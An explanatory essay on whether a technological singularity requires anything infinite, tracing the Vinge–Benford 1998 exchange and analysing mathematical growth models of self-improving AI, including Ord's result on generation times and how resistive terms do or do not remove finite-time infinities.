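# Does a technological singularity imply anything infinite, and which barriers to superhuman intelligence are real?

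## What is a singularity, and did Vinge claim that anything becomes infinite?

A technological singularity is a change in human affairs, caused by greater-than-human intelligence, after which past experience would be a poor guide to events. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge began speaking about the idea in the 1980s and gave its best-known statement in 1993. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity in an equation becomes infinite or has no defined value. Readers who know the mathematical meaning may therefore assume that a technological singularity also requires something infinite, such as infinite intelligence or infinitely fast progress.

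In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that adding a "resistive term", such as friction, to the equation can remove the infinity from any singularity. Vinge replied that he had never meant anything infinite, and that some of the barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Their exchange leaves open whether the idea needs an unbounded quantity, what sort of resistance would stop the process, and how anyone could tell a real limit on superhuman intelligence from an imagined one.

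### Where the word came from

The earliest use of the term that Vinge knew of is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Humanity, he wrote, appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which people could not go on living as they do now. Ulam spent only one sentence on this and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known its technical meaning. In mathematics, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, near an essential singularity. (A point where a function simply climbs to infinity is called a pole.) Ulam may well have meant "essential" in its everyday sense, and he mentioned no infinite quantity.

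In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind a singularity without using the word. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. His stated premises show only that a better machine is possible. An explosion also requires that the process repeat, that each round be quick, and that the gains not dwindle. Whether or not those assumptions hold, leaving human intelligence "far behind" requires only a finite gap.

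*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, combined the two strands. Vinge thought that von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He listed four ways that superhuman intelligence could arise: machines could reach it on their own, computer networks and their users could reach it together, people could be linked very closely with computers, or biology could be used to improve the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

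Vinge expected rapid progress because he compared it with evolution. Natural selection tests variations in the real world, at the pace of real events. Humans can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would have a similar advantage over humans, and could use it to create even more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

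That last phrase is the closest the 1993 essay comes to a literal infinity. If each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink fast enough, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Vinge did not draw that conclusion. He called the process "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth, growth at a constant percentage rate, is finite at every date. He described the singularity itself differently, as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

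Five years later, Vinge explained that he had taken the word from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He liked it as a name for the point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated one. In general relativity, the equations make the curvature of space-time grow without bound at the centre of a black hole, which many physicists take as a sign that the theory has stopped applying. Vinge borrowed the idea of a model failing, but not the infinity. The model he expected to fail was the habit of forecasting the future from the past, which can fail without any quantity becoming infinite. For example, an islander's expectations about what arrives by sea fail when the first steamship appears.

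### The exchange with Benford

Vinge gave this explanation in a web symposium organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity wandered so widely that they rarely examined any one claim. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, though Good was not among them, and Vinge answered their comments. The discussion then moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, for two weeks in September 1998.

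Benford's contribution is two paragraphs long. Michael Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted it in full on the email list before criticizing it. Nielsen, a physicist then at Caltech, had also written one of the thirteen comments.

Benford's main claim is that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. Mathematically, the term also has to be strong enough, but the idea is familiar to any physicist. Drag on a car, for example, acts the whole time and grows as the car speeds up, so the car settles at a top speed. Benford explained that he meant nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support will interrupt any group that tries to pull away. Unlike drag, these interruptions are temporary, like a flat tyre that stops the car until somebody changes the wheel.

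Nielsen replied that even if such interruptions happen, they may be only temporary, and he asked what would stop the rest of humanity from following once they were over. This is a serious objection, because a string of breakdowns only delays a process. To hold it at a finite level, the resistance must keep up with the growth. Nielsen also asked about a superintelligence that could get round all the resistive terms, but this question is weaker because it assumes the power that Benford doubted. He called Benford's main point "rather questionable" and said that it needed more supporting evidence, of which Benford had offered none.

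Benford concluded from the resistance that most of humanity will not take part. This doesn't seem to follow. If glitches keep interrupting a small group that is trying to separate, the gap between it and everyone else should stay smaller. His account of those left behind also changes. In one sentence they are outraged, envious and a threat to the physical safety of the people who have moved on; a few lines later they are "barely aware" that anything has happened. Still, Nielsen found a valuable point here that he had not fully appreciated before. The timescale for an individual who passes through the singularity may be very different from the timescale for the larger population, so anyone who makes a claim about speed has to argue for each separately.

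Benford also claims that the breakaway group would still face "the tough laws of the universe", so nobody would fly faster than light. He adds that command of physical power would still depend on dealing with the rest of us.

Vinge said he disagreed only with the last sentence of this, about dependence. He thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need those who stayed behind. Neither man gave an argument on this point, and it depends on facts about factories and power supplies that nobody had in 1998. Vinge did not dispute the point about physical law. He recalled once suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that a human could state, and whose success one could measure, would be attainable. He accepted that examples in Nielsen's symposium comment showed some clear goals to be out of reach.

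Vinge wrote that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term "would manifest itself". He added that there may be problems nobody has guessed, and that some supposed barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part", though he did not say which ones. Quoting only the second half of that sentence as a rebuttal of Benford omits Vinge's point about unforeseen problems.

In the same set of replies, Vinge proposed a resistive term of his own, and a better one than Benford's. He imagined an analyst in 2050 who must explain why it was obvious all along that no singularity would happen. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Under the Counterpoint, a software system's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each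 doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in machines would produce only linear growth in what they can do. This resistance acts all the time, as drag does. Vinge stressed that he was not proposing the Counterpoint as a true principle and that he had no measure of "effectiveness".

In a post to the email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge ranked the outcomes as he saw them on 15 September. He put a very fast takeoff first, followed by an outcome in which no singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

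### What is left without the infinity

Vinge repeatedly denied that his singularity involved anything infinite. He wrote to Benford that he "certainly" agreed that his version did not imply that anything becomes infinite, although Benford had not used the word "infinite". He told the writer Damien Broderick the same thing. He told another commentator, Damien Sullivan, that he did not expect superhumans to "compute effectively with infinite numbers".

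Peter McCluskey objected to the word "singularity" because of its mathematical overtones. He thought the idea was useful when it led people to expect the future to follow an S-shaped curve, with change that is slow, then fast, then slow again, instead of a straight line. But he thought the word led people with an apocalyptic outlook to expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He proposed renaming the concept "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness is probably its suggestion "that something is going infinite", and he liked "the transcendence" apart from its religious associations. The two men were describing slightly different errors. A square wave is infinitely steep but has a finite height, so someone can expect one without believing that any quantity grows forever.

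The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims that people make when they use the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates minds well beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that people beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge was mistaken about. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

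None of the three requires an infinite quantity. A mind can be far beyond a human one and still have a definite size. Unpredictability is a limit on what forecasters know, and finite things such as next month's weather are already hard to predict. (Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would hold anyway, and whether humans could understand superhuman minds is a separate dispute.) Only verticality sounds infinite, because a truly vertical line has no finite slope. But Vinge treated it as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and said that the speedup would have "the appearance" of verticality over the human phase, in a passage that Hanson included in the email discussion. Vinge did expect the transition to be "superfast", which is still a finite speed, and hoped he was wrong because a slow one would be much safer.

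Vinge summarized his position as the claim that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that progress would then become qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. This exasperated Hanson, who wrote in a post preserved in Finney and colleagues' exchange that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast change would come were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

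Hanson had a point. Removing the infinity answers the objection that infinities do not occur, but it also makes the idea much vaguer. It is easy to refute a claim that intelligence becomes infinite on a certain date, but hard to refute a claim that something big will happen until somebody adds a rate, a size or a date. Benford's point about resistance still applies, though. Friction can determine whether a finite process takes a week or a century, which matters more to anyone living through it than whether a curve has an asymptote.

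### Does anyone expect a literal infinity?

The idea that intelligence could become infinite was certainly circulating in 1998. Hanson's own comment described people who imagine an engineer repeatedly making itself one per cent smarter, and who assume that each one per cent is exactly as hard as the last. A smarter engineer works faster, so each round would be shorter. If the first took a month, infinitely many rounds would fit into 101 months, or about eight and a half years, and intelligence would "explode to infinity". Hanson named nobody who held this view, and he rejected the assumption of equal difficulty because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, wrote that he "no longer" believed in a single point after which development would speed up infinitely, which suggests that he once had.

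The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Hanson invited to comment but who did not, had argued for an infinity. In his book *The Physics of Immortality*, he claimed that life could carry out infinitely many computations before a collapsing universe ended. This claim concerns the last moments of the universe and does not require machines that design better machines. Vinge's argument does not rely on it.

Later writers, both supporters and critics, have mostly described something finite. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh opened his case against the idea with what he called a quibble, that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. The function 1/(1 − t) has a mathematical singularity at t = 1. It equals 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and it has no value at t = 1. The function 2<sup>t</sup>, which grows exponentially, equals 2 at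 t = 1 and remains finite at every later t. Walsh observed that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and he went on to attack that version.

Walsh's second, deeper quibble is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it; on a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line. The same point applies to infinities, though Walsh did not take it that far. Suppose that the number of tasks a machine completes per error at time t is 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The number of errors per task is then 1 − t, which falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1, even though it describes the same machine. Whether an infinity matters therefore depends on which quantity is supposed to be infinite and whether anybody cares about it.

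The philosopher David Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the idea, defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent successors. He gave this definition in *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier article. His target was a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse, which is a large but finite gap. He allowed decades for each of the main stages after human-level AI, so "rapid" did not mean instantaneous.

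The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit, and that no method of improvement extends forever. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required each step to be at least some fixed size. If that size is δ and the distance to the target is D, then about D/δ steps suffice, and the conclusion doesn't depend on what happens after them. Chalmers conceded that McDermott can still deny that steps of a fixed size will keep coming, but that objection is about whether the process gets far enough, not whether it is infinite. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point had fascinated Chalmers in the 1990s, and he was a little disappointed that it had faded from later discussions.

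Everyday use has moved even further from the mathematics. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as though it were a period of time. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, disagreed. They said the term requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and intelligence beyond that of humans, and in their view today's systems provide neither. Their definition is narrower than Vinge's, which also allowed for enhanced humans, but neither they nor Altman used the term to mean that anything becomes infinite.

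Several researchers have modelled AI that speeds up AI research, and some of their models do contain a literal infinity, with a measure of capability passing every finite level before a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord reviewed this work in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and wrote of the rise to infinity, "I'm not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". Modellers typically expect actual growth to depart from the curve at some earlier point, perhaps because an extra term in the equation, Benford's resistive term, starts out tiny and comes to dominate. Ord suggests treating the date of the infinity as physicists often treat a singularity in their own models, as a sign that some process missing from the equation must take over before then. On that reading, the model can still describe growth well over a very large range of capabilities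 before it fails.

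## When does a model of growth reach infinity in a finite time?

Most models of AI that improves AI build on one equation. Let A be the capability of the best current system, on some numerical scale, and suppose that the speed of progress depends only on A:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

The left-hand side is the rate at which A increases. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA<sup>r − 1</sup>. When r is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. As A rises, the rate falls if r is less than 1 and increases if r is greater than 1.

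If A starts at 1, the solution for r = 1 is A = e<sup>kt</sup>. For any other r it is

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]<sup>1/(1 − r)</sup>

For r above 1, the quantity in square brackets shrinks steadily as time passes, and the exponent outside is negative, so A rises as the bracket falls. The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(k(r − 1)), and at that moment A is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. With k = 0.5 a year, the three cases look like this:

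| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After a year, the columns would be hard to tell apart with rough measurements, but three years later one of them is infinite. The r = 0.5 column also passes every finite level eventually, so diminishing returns of this kind slow growth without setting a ceiling. Growth has a ceiling only if something opposing it becomes strong enough to cancel it.

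Growth still reaches infinity in a finite time when the exponent r is only slightly above 1, but it takes longer. With the same k, it takes 20 years if r = 1.1 and 200 years if r = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through such cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found that the singularity moves further into the future as r approaches 1 "but never actually goes away" until r equals 1 exactly.

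Some theorists have treated this as a reason to reject every r except 1. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper which required that knowledge never become infinite in a finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. The first requirement excludes r above 1 and the second excludes r below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. (In the table's r = 0.5 case, A was zero exactly four years before the start.) Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't need to hold for all time, and it seems right to ask only whether the equation fits the period of interest. He also observes that published economic models often seem to use equations chosen to avoid explosive growth. If so, the rarity of infinities in that literature is weak evidence about how real growth behaves.

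### A test for any growth law

Progress need not follow a power of A. Let f(A) be the rate of growth at capability A, whatever its form. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A<sub>0</sub> all the way up is the sum of those small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity

A becomes infinite at t* if this integral is finite, and remains finite at every date if the integral is infinite. The test also requires f to stay positive, since A cannot pass a level at which growth stops. For r = 1.5 and k = 0.5, the integral from 1 is exactly four years. For r = 1 and the same k, every doubling takes 1.39 years, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

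Growth that is faster than exponential doesn't always reach infinity in a finite time, although it does when f(A) is a power of A. An example is f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms and time in years. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A itself grows exponentially, so it is finite at every date, and so is A. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. Before six years are up, it passes 10<sup>100</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

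Moravec found this case in 2003, and also found that squaring the logarithm is enough to make A reach infinity in a finite time. With f(A) = A(log A)<sup>2</sup> and the same starting point, A is infinite after about 1.44 years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests how growth of the A log A kind could arise. A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He argued that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value rises as n log n. Ord admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is narrow, and that a modest amount of duplicated work would push growth out of that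 range.

The upper limit of the integral is infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether the integral is finite unless we assume a form for f. Ord imagines capability growing by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. A forecaster who had only the power-law equation would predict an infinity. But if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which is faster than exponential and always finite.

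### Solomonoff and Moravec

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which predates Vinge's essay, contains the first detailed model in which AI speeds up its own development and growth becomes infinite. Solomonoff noted that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, and assumed that the speed of this progress was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years.

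Ord gives a simplified version of the idea. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling computer speed makes the researchers think twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

Solomonoff's own version kept the human researchers and included a budget. The research community grows at a rate equal to the computing power that yearly spending on AI buys. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Once the community is large, its growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its size, which is the power-law equation with r = 2. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, capacity equal to the entire human computer science community, the model reached infinity after about 4½ years. With a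 tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½. So a hundredfold cut in spending made the wait less than five times as long, and any positive budget led to infinity eventually.

He did not believe in this infinity. He wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he had least trust in the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community within those 11 years was very likely, a large claim that does not depend on the infinity.

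In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. He then decided this was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried a weaker assumption. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, and computers produce the knowledge, growth is exponential. But suppose the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge. Neither assumption looks extravagant, but together they make total computing power rise as the square of knowledge, and the model again reaches infinity in a finite time.

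The same threshold appears if one counts generations of machines. Suppose the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, and so takes 1/n as long to design its successor. The total time is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but so slowly that a million generations take only about 14 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is instead n<sup>2</sup> times as fast, the series is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which adds up to about 1.64. If the first generation takes two years, the model then reaches infinity in about 3.3 years, even though computers don't improve exponentially from one generation to the next. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) wrote that the "most solid finding" of the models he surveyed was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

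Hal Finney, whom Hanson quoted in an email of 1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and "friction" in coordinating ever more computers and people. Recent economic models build such losses into the exponent. Ord traces them to an equation published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1 − β</sup>

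Here L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Now suppose the researchers are AI systems and A measures how efficiently they use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, the amount of AI labour is proportional to A, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. A therefore reaches infinity in a finite time whenever λ is greater than β, even if work is duplicated and ideas get harder to find. Whether λ exceeds β in AI research is an empirical question.

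### Why the length of each round matters

All these equations, such as dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, assume that an improvement starts contributing to the next one the instant it occurs. Real improvements take time to have any effect, because somebody has to design and manufacture the new chip, or train the new model, before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. His main result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends far more on the generation time than on the size of the improvements.

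Suppose A grows by A<sup>2</sup> in each round. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and after ten rounds it has more than 200 digits. If each round takes a year, A is still finite after ten years, because it has gained only ten finite amounts. In the continuous equation dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, with the same start, A reaches infinity after one year, when the version with yearly rounds has only reached 2.

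A cannot become infinite at a finite date if each round adds a finite amount, however large, and the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, however short. The same is true without sudden jumps, if progress today depends smoothly on capability a fixed time ago.

The worked example at the start of this section changes if each round lasts three months and depends only on the capability available when the round began. With r = 1.5 and k = 0.5 as before, A is about 8.5 at year three instead of 16. It is about 40 at year four, when the continuous model gives infinity, and roughly 600 million by year six. The delay removes the infinity but postpones extreme growth by only a couple of years.

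An infinity is still possible if rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that a model of this kind has one exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period;
- the gains add up to infinity, so that A passes every finite level in the course of those rounds.

A reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when both conditions hold. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite. If the second fails, A stays below some finite level even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level before then. The gains don't have to grow. Adding 1 each round meets the second condition, and so does adding 1/n in round n.

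Ord illustrates how sharp the division is with two models. In one, round n takes 1/n of the time of the first round, and each round multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. A never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. In the other, round n takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> of the time of the first round and adds only 1/n to A, yet A does become infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four rounds it has more than 600 digits in the model without an infinity and is about 3 in the model with one. The second model reaches infinity after about 100 times the length of its first round, but when 99 per cent of that time has passed, A is still only about 460. We therefore learn very little from whether a model contains an infinity about which of two processes will be ahead within people's lifetimes.

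The theorem also shows why doubling time can mislead. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from a year in the first round to about a month in the fifth, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who looked only at the doubling time might expect the sequence to reach infinity in a finite time, but it can't, because the generation time stays fixed at a year.

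Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. An AI system can already rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a system better at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Training methods improve over months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects each kind of improvement loop to have some minimum duration. If each round multiplies A by a constant factor, growth will then accelerate while the rounds get shorter and settle into a faster exponential once they reach that minimum. Limits on A itself would later flatten the curve. On this account, faster-than-exponential growth is quite likely for a while, but growth towards infinity is much harder to get.

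### Hanson's and Felten's objections

Hanson's self-improving engineer, whose first 1 per cent gain takes a month, reaches infinity after 101 months. Hanson blamed the assumption that every gain is equally hard. In the equation, this assumption makes the percentage growth rate proportional to A, so r = 2.

His diagnosis is correct but incomplete, because growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if the improvements get somewhat harder. Suppose each improvement is half a per cent harder than the last. The engineer gets faster by 1 per cent a round, so the rounds still shrink, and growth reaches infinity after 202 months, about twice as long as with equal difficulty. If each improvement is exactly 1 per cent harder, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, every round takes a month, and growth is exponential. The rounds lengthen only if difficulty rises faster than that. Starting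 with the easy improvements therefore prevents the infinity only if difficulty rises at least as fast as the engineer's ability to deal with it.

Hanson wrote in 1998 that computers had made engineers much more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design tasks became harder at the same time. We would expect this if difficulty and productivity rose together, so it is evidence against r = 2 for that period. But it doesn't show that the same balance would hold for machines that do the research themselves.

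A minimum generation time also removes Hanson's infinity, even with his assumption of equal difficulty. Suppose each round takes at least a day, perhaps because the engineer must run a test. The rounds shrink from a month to a day over about 98 months, by which time the engineer is about 30 times as smart as when it started. After that it improves by 1 per cent a day and doubles every 70 days. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity in a finite time, though in practice it might look much the same as growth that does.

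The computer scientist Ed Felten made a broader objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, posted around the start of 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He said he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and that "virtually nothing" in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. He added, correctly, that growth faster than exponential need not lead to an infinity; A log A is an example.

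The historical claim is weaker. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the annual growth rate of population rose a thousandfold, from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. Sandberg reports that several authors fitted human population to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date, and that the fit was good until about 1970, when population began to fall behind the curve. He also describes Hanson's analysis, in which three successive exponential modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, fit the history of world output better than a hyperbola does. Under either description, growth sped up enormously over the long run. The population record supports Felten only on the narrower point that population fell below the hyperbola well before the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite.

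Felten's next post began from "having ruled out" faster-than-exponential growth, although his earlier post had argued only that such growth is rare and that an infinite rate is implausible. He then used chess to argue that even exponential growth in machine intelligence was doubtful. For more than 30 years, computing capacity and the performance of algorithms improved exponentially, yet the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, Felten suggested, intelligence might increase at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. It would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

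David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions without enough support. According to an online summary, he draws on a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, as well as in chess.

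Felten's equation does not reach infinity in a finite time, but it follows from the chess record only if a machine's design skill determines the *amount* by which intelligence grows each year. Skill might instead determine the *percentage*, which is how Felten himself describes progress in computing capacity (60 per cent a year). If design skill is the logarithm of intelligence, as he proposes, but sets the percentage growth rate, then intelligence, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Both equations assume the same diminishing returns, yet starting from 2 with a constant of 1 a year, Felten's reaches a little under 10 after five years and the other reaches about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup>. Felten acknowledged that "we can't know for sure" whether designing machines resembles chess, and his argument is enough to show that I. J. Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". We cannot tell from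 the chess record alone which equation applies, partly because chess programs do not design their successors.

### Changing the scale

The straight line also depends on the choice of scale, because the Elo rating, which Felten called the natural measure of skill at chess, is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means that the stronger player can expect to win 64 per cent of the time, odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Ord points out that one could describe the same steady gains in Elo as exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is wrong, and no fact about chess makes one of them the true rate of progress.

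Walsh is therefore right that whether growth is exponential depends on the choice of scale. Taking the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity changes r from 1 to 0, although the machine is the same. Other rescalings change r by less. If one researcher reports A and another reports A<sup>2</sup>, a process with r = 1.5 on the first scale has r = 1.25 on the second, so an estimate of r means little unless its author says what A measures.

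A finite-time infinity is more robust to a change of scale. In the r = 1.5 example, A is 16 at year three and 1,600 at year 3.9, while its logarithm is only 2.8 and 7.4. But the logarithm also passes every finite level before year four, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. Taking logarithms repeatedly makes the curve look flatter for longer but doesn't change the date of the infinity. It also can't create an infinity in a model that lacks one. People who disagree about whether growth is "really" exponential may just be using different scales, but switching to logarithms won't resolve a dispute about whether A becomes infinite at a finite date.

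A measure whose scale has an end can reach that end in a finite time, and the same change can be infinite on another scale. When errors per task fall to zero, for example, tasks per error go to infinity. The end of the scale may be an ordinary attainable score, such as a perfect mark in a test, or it may conceal something that really is unbounded. Ord compares this with the history of black holes. The first mathematical description of one, which Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916, had an infinity at the event horizon as well as at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates.

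A popular measure of AI progress could produce an infinity of the harmless kind. The research organisation METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon were infinite, length would no longer stop the system from completing the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and other systems might do harder tasks with far less computing power. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so he doubts that its rise to infinity would shorten generation times.

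## What kind of resistance removes the infinity?

The power-law equation has no term that pushes back against growth. Benford's claim is that a simple resistive term exists for every singularity and will remove it, and a few lines of algebra are enough to test that. Let x be any growing quantity, with time in years, and take the case r = 2:

dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup>

If x starts at 2, it becomes infinite after half a year. The simplest resistance in physics is a drag proportional to x itself, so subtract that:

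dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup> − kx

With k = 1, x still becomes infinite, only now after about 0.69 years. The drag halves the growth rate at the start, but by the time x reaches 100 it takes away 1 per cent, and after that it hardly matters. For any starting value x<sub>0</sub> above k, the infinity arrives at

t* = (1/k) ln[x<sub>0</sub>/(x<sub>0</sub> − k)]

This drag does determine whether growth begins. If x starts below k, the drag exceeds the drive from the start and x shrinks towards zero. If k = 1 and x starts just above it, at 1.01, x rises only to 1.08 in the first two years and becomes infinite after 4.6 years. Without the drag, it would become infinite in just under one year.

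The glitches that Benford described don't remove this infinity either. If breakdowns stop all work nine-tenths of the time, the growth rate falls to x<sup>2</sup>/10, and the infinity comes ten times as late. Breakdowns would remove the infinity only if they took up a growing share of the time as x rises, until almost none was left for progress.

Now subtract a term that grows faster than the drive:

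dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup> − cx<sup>3</sup>

At x = 1/c the two terms cancel and growth stops, so x never becomes infinite. Let c be one millionth and let x start at 1. Without resistance, x would become infinite after exactly one year. With resistance, x reaches half a million about six minutes after the one-year mark, and three minutes later it is within 1 per cent of its plateau of a million. Benford is right about this equation in the sense that nothing in it is infinite, but I doubt the difference would matter to anyone living through that year.

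Other powers of x give very different results with the same tiny constant:

| Resistance (c = one millionth) | What happens to x, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| none | infinite after one year |
| cx | infinite about 16 seconds later |
| cx<sup>2</sup> | infinite about 32 seconds later |
| cx<sup>2.1</sup> | levels off at 10<sup>60</sup> |
| cx<sup>3</sup> | levels off at 1 million |
| cx<sup>4</sup> | levels off at 1,000 |

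To remove the infinity, resistance must eventually grow at least as fast as the drive. Matching the drive's growth isn't always enough: with resistance of 0.99x<sup>2</sup>, x still becomes infinite after 100 years, and growth stops only when the constant reaches 1. If resistance grows even slightly faster than the drive, the infinity disappears whatever the constant. Growth then levels off at a height that depends on both the constant and the exponent, and that can be anything from a modest multiple of the starting level to a number with 60 zeros. So we can't infer how far growth will go from a proof that it cannot be infinite.

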